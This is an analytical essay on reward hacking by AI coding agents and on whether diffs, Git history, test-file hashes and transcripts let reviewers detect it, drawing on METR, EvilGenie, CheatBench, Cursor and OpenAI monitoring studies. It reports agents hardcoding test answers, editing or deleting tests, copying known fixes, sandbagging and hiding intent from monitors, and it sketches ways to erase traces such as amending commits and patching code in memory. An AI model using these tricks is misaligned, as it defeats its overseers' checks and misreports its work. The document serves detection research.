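# Durable code records and the detection of reward hacking

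## Reward hacking in code and the claim about records

A coding agent is a language model that works through a programming task in many steps, reading and editing files and running commands. Given a description of a bug, it might search the project, change some lines, run the program, read the error message and try again. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score (the reward), and the developers adjust the model to make what it did in high-scoring attempts more likely.

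Having an engineer read every attempt to produce that number would be far too slow, but code can be scored with automatic tests. Each test is a short piece of code that runs the agent's program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. For example, if the task is to write a function that sorts a list of numbers, one test might pass in `[3, 1, 2]` and check that the function returns `[1, 2, 3]`. If every test passes, the attempt earns its reward. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* credits many of the recent gains in AI reasoning to training on checkable rewards like these.

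The user wants a function that sorts any list, including an empty one and one with repeated numbers, but four tests cover only four lists. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls passing tests a proxy for working code, in the same way that user ratings are a proxy for helpful conversation. Training improves the proxy directly, and improves the real goal only to the extent that the two are correlated. Developers must therefore design training tasks carefully, as NIST, the US standards agency, points out. Otherwise, models converge on unintended solutions that happen to earn a high reward.

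Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure of a task by a route its designers did not intend, without doing the task. For the sorting function, one line is enough:

`if numbers == [3, 1, 2]: return [1, 2, 3]`

A function that simply returns the sorted list a test expects will pass that test without being able to sort any other list. Programmers call this hardcoding. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents agents with programming problems on which they could easily cheat, for instance by hardcoding the test cases or editing the test files.

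Real agents have gone much further. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates the most advanced models, published examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, most of them from OpenAI's o3. On one task o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. Its code searched the running scoring program for the correct answer, which the program had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled the step that let the scorer measure the time taken, so the routine seemed to take almost no time. On another task o3 replaced the equality operator so that every comparison with the correct answer returned true.

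Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of this. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics routine adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, though, it reliably answered that its hacks did fit what the user wanted. METR also concedes that "reward" is a loose word here, because a model receives no reward during evaluation. The assumption is that the model learned to cheat in training, where cheating was rewarded, and kept doing so during evaluation.

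### What a run leaves behind

After the agent finishes work on the sorting function, a file remains on the disk. An *artifact* is any file the work leaves behind, such as source code, a test file, or a patch (a set of changes that someone can apply to another copy of the project). A *diff* lists, line by line, what changed between two versions of a file. Here it would show the `if` line above with a plus sign in front of it. Most programmers keep their projects in a system such as Git, which stores each saved set of changes as a "commit", with its time and stated author. The full sequence of commits is the *version history*.

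The run that made the product can also leave records. A *transcript* is the step-by-step record of the run: the instructions, the agent's written reasoning, its commands and their results. A *log* is a record written by the surrounding system, such as a server, network or file system, rather than by the agent. The difference matters when the agent is under suspicion, because much of a transcript is the agent's own account.

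The *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers, and it can be surprisingly frank. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives "Let's hack" as a typical example from models about to subvert a task. OpenAI's researchers found such passages with a *monitor*, a program (usually another language model) that reads a model's output or transcript and flags suspected misbehavior. They used a monitor because they considered it impractical, and perhaps impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a more skilled programmer.

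### How common it is now

Two scoreboards from late 2026 show large differences between models in current cheating rates. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave nine agents ten kinds of work, most of them with a planted opportunity to cheat. Overall rates ran from 11.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. In the software category, the agents had to fix real bugs as a job-interview test, with the existing fix available in the Git history or on the web. Deliberately searching for that fix counted as cheating, even if the search failed. Rates in this category ran from 0% for three agents, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol (72% overall), to 68% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with Grok 4.7 at 15%. The startup Gray Swan uses different scenarios and gets lower figures, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds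 Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*: 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios, 4.1% for Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Low scores on either scoreboard need careful interpretation, and Phan and colleagues warn that a low score on theirs shows only that an agent passed up the opportunities they had planted.

Detecting reward hacking has not eliminated it. OpenAI and METR had both described the behavior in detail by June 2025, yet on 22 September 2026 the lowest overall rate on CheatBench was still 48.2%, as Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported. The lowest rate fell to 11% only when one new model, Opus 5.5, was added. Older models did better on matched tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer agents did, and acted on fewer of those they found. But Rogero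 compares several studies and finds them split on whether more capable models hack more often.

Asking some models not to reward hack works better than it used to. METR tried several prompt wordings on o3, with twenty runs each, and counted how often the model's first response contained a plan to hack. In the table Rogero reprints, the rate was 80% with the original prompt and 70% with a plain request not to reward hack. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to their prompts, GPT-6 Astra's mean score fell from 47.4% to 2.8%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 74.9% to 58.9%.

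Reward hacking persists partly because training reinforces it. A hack that the scorer misses earns a reward, which makes the next version of the model more inclined to hack. Punishing the hacks that are noticed can also cause problems. OpenAI penalized models for incriminating thoughts and found that most of the misbehavior continued, but the models now hid their intent. Mantas Mazeika, one of the CheatBench researchers, told IT Brew that this worry was mostly theoretical until recently.

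### Where the claim comes from

The optimistic half of the claim comes from METR's 2025 post, in which METR explained why the cheating it had seen so far was fairly harmless. The hacks were straightforward, and when o3's code didn't work, the fault was generally "easy to notice by glancing at the code" or by trying the program. The agents also wrote openly about their methods.

METR made this remark about the models of early 2025, and people sometimes read more into it than METR meant. In the same post, METR wrote that detecting reward hacking "can be quite difficult", because even on tasks with an automatic score it may take a specialist to tell a clever optimization from a brittle trick. METR's own searches started from suspicious scores on some tasks and a monitor's flags on others, and each missed cases that the other found. METR also thought developers could easily make hacks less obvious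 by training models against a monitor until only the subtle hacks survived. The remark isn't evidence about durability either, since a glance at the code works just as well while the agent is still running.

The pessimistic half is older and more general. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that humanity probably survives if this loop works for AI, so the dangerous cases are mostly those where it breaks. He mentions two already familiar ways for it to break, a sudden jump in capability that leaves no second try and a model that behaves well in order to deceive, but spends most of the essay on more ordinary ones.

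In one example, an executive pays his developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers make their programs stop reporting errors. The software still fails, but nobody sees the problems or fixes them, so the customers are no better off. Wentworth thinks that training a model on human approval similarly repairs some faults and makes the rest harder to see. He cites a simulated hand that learned to place itself in front of a ball so that human judges thought it had grasped the ball. The executive's firm presumably kept a version history with every deleted error message still in it, but this wouldn't have helped him because he was looking at the dashboard instead.

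In other cases, people can see the problem but can't judge it. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching a stranger make gunpowder. One AI adviser tells him that the powder will explode, another that the procedure is a ritual for seeing distant places, and the lord lacks the background to tell which is right, even if the two debate in front of him. Leaded gasoline was also hard to judge, because it ran well in engines and its harm took decades to show. Wentworth also borrows a distinction from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, between persuading someone and helping them work out what is true. Trial and error works well for persuasion, since one can count the people persuaded, but it is much less useful for helping people work out what is true.

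A commenter under the essay objected that Wentworth had set up a false choice between a loop that works and a loop that fails. The commenter argued that real techniques fix some problems and hide others, and that what matters is whether they fix enough. Wentworth answered that companies will fix the visible faults anyway for commercial reasons, so research on those faults adds little to the chances of survival. The commenter's view fits reward hacking in code better than the choice between working and failing does, because reviewers catch some hacks and miss others, and the models improve unevenly.

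### The claim, premise by premise

The claim that people could see cheating in code because code leaves durable records comes from combining METR and Wentworth. Neither states it in full.

1. Reward hacks in code leave records, such as changed files, diffs, commits and transcripts, that outlast the run.
2. A reviewer can tie those records to the model that produced them.
3. People caught the hacks by means of these records, and would not have caught them otherwise.
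4. Advice, summaries and speech leave no comparable record.

Therefore success in catching cheating in code need not carry over to models that advise, summarize or persuade.

The first two premises are fairly easy to test, since they concern what tools store and what names they attach to it. Premise 4 is less obvious than it looks, because a chat service can keep every word of its advice for as long as Git keeps a commit. The premise therefore depends on what "comparable" means, and the real difference may be whether a reviewer has any way to check the stored advice.

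Premise 3 is the hardest to establish because it is about what would have happened without the records. The premise is that the records were a precondition of catching the hacks, so one hack caught without any lasting record would count against it. Whether a catch meets that description depends on what "record" means. A user who tries the sorting function on a second list will see it fail without needing a diff, commit or transcript, but he does need the function. If the function itself counts as the record, premise 3 becomes nearly trivial for this kind of catch, since nobody can examine a program that no longer exists. For the premise to be substantial, "record" has to include more than the finished product.

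A precondition for catching a hack is easy to confuse with a sufficient condition or a helpful one. Records would be *sufficient* if having them guaranteed that hacks were caught. METR's missed cases rule that out, because the transcripts of those runs were available to read. Records are *helpful* if they make catching a hack more likely or easier. This is a much weaker claim, and most of the documented cases can support it directly, because someone found the hack by reading a diff or a transcript. Those cases don't show that the record was a precondition. That would require ruling out the other ways the hack could have come to light, such as an implausibly high score or a program that broke the first time anyone used it.

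## What diffs, test files and version history preserve

A very small program is enough to test the first premise, that a hack in code leaves a record that outlasts the run. In this hypothetical example, a British company's customers type dates with the day first, such as `03/04/2025` for 3 April. The function `parse_date` should convert these dates to the form `2025-04-03`, but it reads the month first and returns `2025-03-04`, so three tests fail. The company asks a coding agent to repair the function.

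An honest repair swaps two words (the minus sign marks the line that the agent removed):

```
 def parse_date(text):
-    month, day, year = text.split("/")
+    day, month, year = text.split("/")
     return f"{year}-{month}-{day}"
```

A reviewer can see from the diff that the new line applies to every date and that the agent didn't change the tests, but not whether the repair is right. To judge that, she has to know that the customers write the day first. She also has to think of problems the agent didn't fix, such as the function still accepting 31 February.

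Alternatively, the agent could write the three expected answers into the function:

```
 def parse_date(text):
+    if text == "03/04/2025": return "2025-04-03"
+    if text == "25/12/2025": return "2025-12-25"
+    if text == "01/02/2024": return "2024-02-01"
     month, day, year = text.split("/")
     return f"{year}-{month}-{day}"
```

All three tests now pass, but the reviewer sees three complete dates written into a function that should handle any date. The faulty line is still underneath, so a customer who types `05/06/2025` for 5 June still gets 6 May. The same three dates appear in the test file, which is almost certainly where the agent got them.

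The agent could also leave the function as it was and change the tests. Each line below checks that the function returns the answer on the right:

```
-assert parse_date("03/04/2025") == "2025-04-03"
-assert parse_date("25/12/2025") == "2025-12-25"
-assert parse_date("01/02/2024") == "2024-02-01"
+assert parse_date("03/04/2025") == "2025-03-04"
+assert parse_date("25/12/2025") == "2025-25-12"
+assert parse_date("01/02/2024") == "2024-01-02"
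```

The tests now expect exactly what the broken function returns. The Christmas date shows that the edit is wrong, because 25 can't be a month. If the company had tested only the other two dates, the reviewer would find the edit harder to judge. If the customers were American, the new answers would be right and the old tests wrong, and an agent making an honest correction would produce the same diff. The diff records what the agent changed in either case, but whether the agent cheated depends on whether the customers are American, which neither file records.

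### How Git keeps the record

According to Git's description of its data model, a commit records the full contents of every file in the project, along with the author, the time, a message and the name of its parent, the commit before it. Git saves space by reusing its existing copies of files that haven't changed. It doesn't store diffs, but computes them on request by comparing a commit with its parent.

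The name of a commit is a hash, here a string of 40 characters that Git computes from the commit's contents. Identical contents always give the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one. Because the contents include the parent's name, the names form a chain:

```
name 1 = hash(files 1, author, time, message)
name 2 = hash(files 2, name 1, author, time, message)
name 3 = hash(files 3, name 2, author, time, message)
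```

Suppose commit 1 contains the date parser, commit 2 adds the three tests and commit 3 is the agent's work. To hide its edited tests, the agent could put the wrong answers into commit 2, so that the tests seemed to have contained them from the start. The diff for commit 3 would then show no edited tests. But the altered commit 2 has a new name, and since that name is part of commit 3, commit 3 gets a new name too. According to Git's *Data Assurance* page, anyone who has a commit's name can therefore check that nobody has changed the history before it.

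This only helps someone who noted the name before the change. With the name alone, she can tell that the history changed, but she needs an earlier copy to see what it contained before. The company in this example has one because it owned the project before the agent started. The agent's own commits don't have this protection until somebody else copies them.

Programmers routinely rewrite those commits. They often "amend" their last commit, for instance to correct a typo, and Git replaces it with a new commit that has the same parent. The old commit stays on the machine for a while because a local list called the reflog still includes it. After that entry expires, Git may delete the commit. Git also doesn't share the reflog with other machines. An agent could therefore commit the three hardcoded dates, amend the commit to contain the honest fix, and hand over a history with no sign of its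 first attempt.

Amending is riskier once the commit has gone to a shared server, and the Git manual advises against it. *Taking Control of Your Git History*, a programmer's guide, explains that the server still has the old commit, so Git reports the local copy as one commit ahead of the server and one behind. A "forced push" then overwrites the server's version of the history. After that, a reviewer who wanted to see the original commit would probably need a copy that a colleague had downloaded earlier.

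A commit's hash covers the author's name along with everything else in the commit, but it doesn't show that the named person or program did the work.

### Fingerprints of the test files

A company that only wants to know whether the agent changed the tests doesn't need Git. It can hash the test file before and after the run and compare the two hashes, which will differ if the file has changed.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, used this method to study whether agents cheat less when they have an "escalation channel", a tool for reporting a broken test to a human. Eight models attempted nine contest problems with faulty tests, five times under each of four conditions, for 1,440 runs in total. The agents had the reporting tool, a written policy against reward hacking, both or neither, depending on the condition. The system that ran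 the experiment fingerprinted the two test files at the start and end of every run. A separate judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, checked each final solution for hardcoded answers.

The fingerprints revealed edits in 95 runs, and the judge had found no reward hacking in 93 of them. The judge had little chance of catching these edits, because it received only the problem and the final solution, and an agent can edit a test without leaving any trace in the solution. In the date parser example with edited tests, such a judge would see the original function and label it an honest failure. The fingerprint has the opposite weakness and would miss the hardcoded dates, because the agent put all of them in the function's own file.

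Gomez counted every test edit as reward hacking, which is debatable because the final answer was correct in 70 of the 95 runs. In ten others, all by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the solution was wrong but passed the altered tests, which most people would call cheating. In the remaining 15, either the solution was wrong and didn't pass, or the evidence was inconclusive. So many answers were correct partly because the original tests rejected some valid solutions. An agent that loosens such a test may well be repairing it, like the agent with American customers.

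Gomez defends the rule as clear enough to set before looking at the data. It also matches the written policy, which prohibits changing the tests whatever the outcome. Another reason to count the edits is that the agents mentioned the change in their submitted answer in only 3 of the 95 runs, so a user who saw the tests pass would usually not have known that they had been changed.

The rule affects the rates more than the study's conclusion. Together, the tool and the policy reduced reward hacking from 23.6% of runs to 5.3%. Leaving out the edits that came with correct solutions would make those rates roughly 15% and 4%, a similar proportional fall.

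A changed hash shows that the test file was edited, but very little about how. The hash changes whether the edit adds a blank line or deletes every test, so someone still has to read the diff.

### EvilGenie: three detectors and a human check

The nine faulty problems come from EvilGenie, which Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld revised in May 2026. The benchmark has 154 problems, all from the "hard" category of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. For each one, the agent gets a folder with the problem statement, a solution file to fill in, a file of test cases and a script that runs them. The agent has ten minutes and can read, edit and run anything in the folder.

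In the nine problems that the researchers call ambiguous, the tests reject valid answers or contradict the problem statement. One problem asks for a pair of whole numbers that meet a condition. For the input 1, any pair whose second number is 1 is valid, but the tests accept only `(20250126, 1)`, so an agent can hardly pass without copying the expected answer. The other 145 problems don't have this fault.

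The first detector is a set of held-out tests. Before the run, the researchers remove a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. They flag any solution that passes all the visible tests and fails at least one of the hidden ones. The hardcoded date parser would fail if the hidden tests included a fourth date whose day and month differ.

The second detector is a language-model judge that reads the problem statement and the final solution, then classifies the solution as reward hacking, a legitimate attempt or a "heuristic". A heuristic solution follows a rule that works for many inputs but doesn't solve the general problem, as would a date parser that put the day first only for dates in 2024 and 2025. The researchers consider heuristics undesirable but don't count them as reward hacking. The third detector flags any change to the two test files, including deletion.

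A person then reviewed 27 cases, including everything that a judge or another detector had flagged. The researchers only spot-checked the rest, so the number of confirmed hacks is a minimum. They tested three commercial coding agents in this way, with these results on the 145 sound problems:

| Agent | Legitimate, right answer | Legitimate, wrong answer | Heuristic | Hardcoded answers | Edited tests | Deleted tests |
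|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 77.2% | 21.4% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 42.1% | 35.2% | 20.7% | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 58.6% | 37.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 3.4% |

Outright hacking was rare here, with five cases in 435 runs. It was much more common on the nine ambiguous problems, where Codex hardcoded answers on four, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two.

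Lynch, Rosenfeld and their co-author also ran ten models in a common setup, with GPT-5 as the only judge and without the held-out tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stood out for hacking on the sound problems. Anthropic's later reasoning models hacked less, but there was no significant trend over time across all developers. The researchers add that a falling rate on a fixed set of problems could mean that models now hack on harder problems instead.

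In the combined published results for the three commercial agents, held-out tests flagged only seven of the 14 reward hacks that the reviewer confirmed. They also flagged seven other solutions, of which three were heuristics and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Of the seven hacks that the held-out tests missed, four passed both the visible and held-out tests. The other three failed even the visible tests, because Claude Code had hardcoded only some of the answers. Anyone who looks for cheating only among solutions that pass the visible tests will miss such cases.

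Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions to sound problems also passed every test, including the hidden ones. The hidden tests came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps. If all the company's test dates fell in 2024 and 2025, hiding some of them wouldn't expose a parser that works only for those two years.

The judges did better. Seven models judged the 308 solutions from Codex and Claude Code. On the sound problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed none of the confirmed hacks, GPT-4.1 made no errors, and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four hacks. On the ambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised two false alarms and missed two hacks. Both misses were on a problem whose test wrongly expected an answer containing zero, although the problem allowed only positive numbers. In one published example, the agent had added special code to produce the zero. A judge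 that doesn't see the tests could easily take that code for an honest mistake.

The researchers call the judges highly effective in unambiguous cases, but they had few hacks to test them on. Only four of the confirmed hacks in those 308 solutions were on sound problems. The human reviewer mostly saw what the detectors had flagged, so a hack that every judge missed and that passed the held-out tests would probably have stayed labelled "legitimate". The researchers think this is unlikely to have happened often. They also expect judging to be harder in large codebases than in short contest solutions. When METR checked its own GPT-5 runs, on more complex tasks, its judge missed one in six hacks, the same share as in EvilGenie, but raised false alarms in 4.6% of cases, compared with about 1% in EvilGenie.

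Test-edit detection flagged only Gemini's runs. In one run, Gemini rewrote the test script because it seemed to have a problem with input and output, and also removed the script's time limit. Its solution was correct even under the original script, but the researchers still counted the edit as a hack, a precedent that Gomez cites for her own rule. In five other runs (six, according to another passage of the paper), Gemini deleted the test script after passing the tests, apparently because training had taught it to clean up its own temporary files. The researchers called this misbehavior but not reward hacking, since it didn't help Gemini pass.

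### Hacks that leave no mark in the final files

All of these detectors work on the files that exist when the run ends. Some hacks leave those files in the same state an honest agent would, or don't change them at all.

An agent can cheat by changing a program in memory while it runs, without changing its files. A running Python program keeps its functions in memory, where other code can replace them. The agent with the date parser could open an interactive session, load the tests, replace `parse_date` with a function that returns the three expected answers, run the tests and report that they pass. When it closes the session, the replacement disappears. The diff is empty and the fingerprint of the test file is unchanged. The company would still find out that the report was false if it ran the tests itself, because all three would fail again. It could then reject the report without having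 any record of how the agent produced it.

Most changes in memory aren't this well hidden. When o3 replaced the equality operator in METR's test, the instruction to do so was in the code it submitted, where anyone could read it. The policy Gomez gave agents prohibits several such tricks. If the submitted code performs the trick, the diff contains it even though the test files are unchanged.

An agent could also avoid leaving a trace by making temporary changes. It could save a copy of the three date tests, edit them to expect the wrong answers, run them to get a passing report and then restore the originals. The fingerprints from the start and end of the run would match. The agent could also create a helper file that makes every test pass and delete it before finishing. Git keeps the intermediate version only if someone stores it in the repository before the agent removes it. EvilGenie's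 detector caught Gemini's deletions because the test script was there at the start, but comparing the folder before and after the run would miss a file that the agent both created and deleted in between.

An agent may also skip part of the work without changing the product. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives agents multi-step tasks with shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from information stored alongside the task. Across 13 models, agents took such shortcuts at rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. If the skipped check would have passed, the final files may be identical to those of an agent that ran it.

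The same is true of an answer that the agent looked up instead of deriving. Lynch and Rosenfeld note that agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, found solutions in future commits. An agent that copied the one-line date fix from a later commit would produce a diff identical to the honest one, and the function would pass the same held-out tests.

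## What transcripts and logs add

Suppose the company fixed its date parser long ago and has since published the whole project. A research group turns the old bug into a benchmark task by restoring the project to the day before the fix and asking agents to repair `parse_date`. Two agents submit the same one-line repair. One of them ran these commands, with shortened results on the right:

```
cat parser.py
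python -c "...parse_date('03/04/2025')"   2025-03-04
cat test_parser.py                        expects 2025-04-03
(edits parser.py: swaps month and day)
pytest                                    3 passed
```

The other took a different route:

```
git log --all --grep="date"               e41c09a Fix day/month order
git show e41c09a                          (the company's own fix)
(edits parser.py: swaps month and day)
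pytest                                    3 passed
```

The group had restored the files to an earlier date but left the later commits in the Git history, where the `--all` option lists them. The two patches are identical, so only a record of the steps can distinguish the runs.

Copying the fix is cheating in the benchmark because the group wants to know whether an agent can repair a bug that nobody has fixed yet. But an engineer at the company who found a colleague's finished repair on another branch ought to use it. A reviewer therefore needs the task's rules as well as the commands. NIST's AI testing centre, CAISI, uses language models to review its transcripts. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025), these models became more reliable reviewers when the centre gave them the intended solution, and raised fewer false alarms when it wrote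 clearer rules into the tasks.

### The argument for log analysis

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that nobody should trust an agent's benchmark score without examining how the agent got it. They use "log" to mean everything from the instructions to the agent's reasoning, commands and final grade, which includes transcripts.

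A company that chooses an agent by its score assumes that the score reflects ability, that the ability will carry over to its own work, and that the agent won't do damage along the way. A pass or fail result can't confirm any of this. The score is too high if the agent copied a patch, and it can be too low if the agent fails on purpose. In one test, o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly to avoid a penalty for doing too well. An agent that fails because of a small syntax error also gets the same zero as one that fails by deleting a Git branch.

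The paper's case study is about faulty benchmark tasks and differences between agents, not cheating. In τ-Bench Airline, an agent plays a customer-service worker who must follow a written policy while talking to a simulated customer. Kirgis and his co-authors used language models to search the logs of 13 agents for signs of faulty tasks, then checked each suspect task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty, for example because the official answer contradicted the policy. Removing them raised the average share of tasks that an agent could solve five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in to a pushy customer and break the policy.

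Kirgis and colleagues accept in theory that better benchmarks could remove the need to check for reward hacking, but they doubt that anyone can foresee every shortcut in a long task. They also argue that a benchmark exists to predict what the agent will do elsewhere. An agent that can only copy the date fix, for example, would be useless on a new bug. This is their response to critics who might say that any win counts and that finding an unexpected shortcut shows skill.

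The remaining, more practical objection is that log analysis takes money that could pay for more test runs. Logs can run to a million tokens (short pieces of text), so evaluators need language models to read them, and somebody then has to evaluate those models. Kirgis and his co-authors reply that looking for one specific behavior in a text is far easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model can be a poor agent and still a good reader. This reply is convincing for behavior that somebody has already described but less so for hacks that nobody has foreseen, and the paper's answer to the first objection depends on those unforeseen hacks.

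### How METR found o3's hacks

METR searched for o3's hacks in two ways because its two sets of tasks produce different kinds of scores. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, a hack can produce an impossibly good result, such as a routine that takes almost no time. METR read the runs with abnormally high scores, found hacks in three groups of tasks, and then read every o3 run in those groups. Reading every run revealed far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so hadn't raised the score.

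High scores don't help identify reward hacking on HCAST, METR's other set of software tasks. Many of these tasks are pass or fail, and none can score above 1, so a successful hack can get the same score as a legitimate solution. METR instead had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the transcripts, point out any step that looked like cheating and estimate the probability that it was intentional. Both methods raised so many false alarms that METR used them only to choose which runs people should review.

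By this count, an early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of HCAST runs. It hacked in about 30% of RE-Bench runs, more than 43 times as often, and on one task it eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that o3 hacked more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring program there, though the tasks may also have been harder. Part of the gap may come from how people looked for hacks, since they read whole groups of RE-Bench runs but only the HCAST runs that the monitor had flagged.

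To find out how much each method missed, METR tried both on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), this time without reading the additional runs. The check for high scores found three real hacks and the monitor found four. Two of these were the same, so together the methods found five.

Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of animal populations. The score check found two of the monitor's four hacks, or half. If it also found half of all the hacks, its three finds imply a total of six, which means both methods missed one. With so few cases, this is only a rough guess. It also assumes that a hack missed by one method is no harder for the other to find, which may be too optimistic, because a subtle hack that raises the score only slightly could easily escape both. METR thought it might have significantly underestimated the amount of hacking, though it also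 called its monitor crude and easy to improve.

When the model described its hack outright, METR's human reviewers could rely on that explanation. Otherwise, they had to read the code closely. A few runs stayed ambiguous even with the full transcript. On one set of programming-contest questions, the agent often assumed that the answers were stored nearby and tried to write code to read them, but there were no stored answers. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that it isn't clear whether trying to read nonexistent answers is cheating.

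### Looking up the fix

SWE-bench contains tasks like the date parser example, built from bugs since fixed in public projects. In 2025 Jacob Kahn and others reported on the benchmark's GitHub page that agents could read future fixes in a project's repository history. CAISI notes that others could later assess how much this loophole had affected the results because SWE-bench publishes transcripts of the runs on its leaderboard.

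At first the effect seemed small. CAISI used a language model to search its own SWE-bench transcripts for cheating and had people confirm the successful cases. OpenAI's o3 had solved 2 of 498 tasks by looking up a newer version of the code. Anthropic's Opus 4 had viewed some future commits, but never the one containing the fix it needed.

By 2026 some agents were doing much more of this. Over one weekend, a model that the developer Poolside was training gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro, a related benchmark, and reached about 64%. That would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models. The company's evaluators suspected a hack because the model's scores on other benchmarks had not risen similarly. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) traces the hack to the Git history. In one transcript the agent searched every branch for the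 name of a function, found the commit that fixed it and printed the whole diff.

Poolside removed the extra history, reviewed more runs, and found that some agents had tried to download the original project from GitHub. When Poolside blocked GitHub, agents looked for the solution in web archives and software package registries. Poolside learned about these later loopholes only by reading more transcripts, which supports the reply that Kirgis and colleagues gave to calls for better benchmarks. Some of the behavior in the transcripts was hard to classify. For example, one agent had studied a published program that solved a similar problem, which a good engineer would also do.

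Cursor, which sells a coding tool, tried to measure how common such lookups were. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) describes how a language model audited 731 SWE-bench Pro transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8 in its "Max" setting. The auditor saw the problem and all of the agent's steps, but not whether the run had passed. It judged that in 63% of the successful resolutions the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of deriving it. In 57% of all the transcripts the agent found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it took the fix from the Git history. The maintainers of SWE-bench had already removed the future commits from their own copies of the tasks, but Cursor was using older copies.

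Cursor then reran the benchmark with the history deleted and the internet blocked, except for package registries. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. This comparison would have exposed a problem even if Cursor had kept no transcripts, but it couldn't have shown in which runs the models cheated, or how.

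The audit and the rerun also measure different things. If 63% of Opus's successes were copied, copied fixes made up about 55 points of its 87.1% score, yet it lost only 14 points when it could no longer look up the answers. Apparently, it could have repaired most of the bugs whose fixes it copied by itself.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells Composer, which competes with Opus, and it recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench, over public ones. However, Jain reports that Composer had the largest drop of any model on SWE-bench Pro. A bigger concern is that the post doesn't report how often people agreed with the auditor, so the 63% is one language model's judgment. The drop in scores doesn't depend on that judgment, but blocking the internet may also have cut off legitimate help, such as documentation.

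In an ordinary project, reviewers consult the version history to find out who changed what. In these cases, agents could read the history too and used it to cheat. Cursor stopped this by deleting the history before each run and restoring it only for scoring. The evidence of cheating was in the transcript, where a command such as `git show` appeared shortly before a matching edit.

Removing the answers doesn't necessarily stop agents from looking for them. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes tasks used to train a model at Alibaba. The team had deleted all commits later than the bug, but the agent still searched the repository's history in 21% of runs. Those runs passed slightly less often than average (56.6%, compared with 60.0%). The agent retrieved some other copy of the solution in only 4.3% of runs, but 72.3% of those passed. The team could tell these groups apart only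 because it had logged the agent's commands, network requests and file access.

### What the chain of thought adds

A command that prints the official fix is incriminating whether or not the agent explains it. Other actions are easier to misread, and the agent's written reasoning can help clarify them. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known measurement of how much that reasoning helps. It is the paper behind OpenAI's post about models that wrote "Let's hack".

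The researchers were training a new reasoning model on programming tasks and rewarded it for passing all the tests. The model found two hacks that worked almost everywhere. It could call `exit(0)`, which exploited a bug to leave the environment before all the tests had run, or write `raise SkipTest`, which made the testing system skip tests.

Two monitors, both OpenAI's GPT-4o prompted to look for this sort of behavior, checked the agent's work during training. The "action monitor" received the agent's tool calls and final outputs, while the "chain-of-thought monitor" also received its reasoning. Recall is the share of real hacks that a monitor flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were right.

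| Monitor | Recall, `exit(0)` | Recall, `raise SkipTest` | Recall, both hacks | Approximate precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The action monitor did worse on `exit(0)`, probably because legitimate programs also use that line to report that they finished without an error, whereas the name `SkipTest` makes its purpose clear. Precision is approximate because the monitors looked for any kind of hack, but the researchers counted a flag as correct only if it matched one of these two hacks.

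A simple text search for the two tricks gave the true number of hacks, so every hack in the comparison was visible in the agent's code. The action monitor had access to that code but missed 40% of the hacks. The reasoning helped the other monitor recognize what the code was for. Once people knew about the tricks, they could find them without reading any reasoning.

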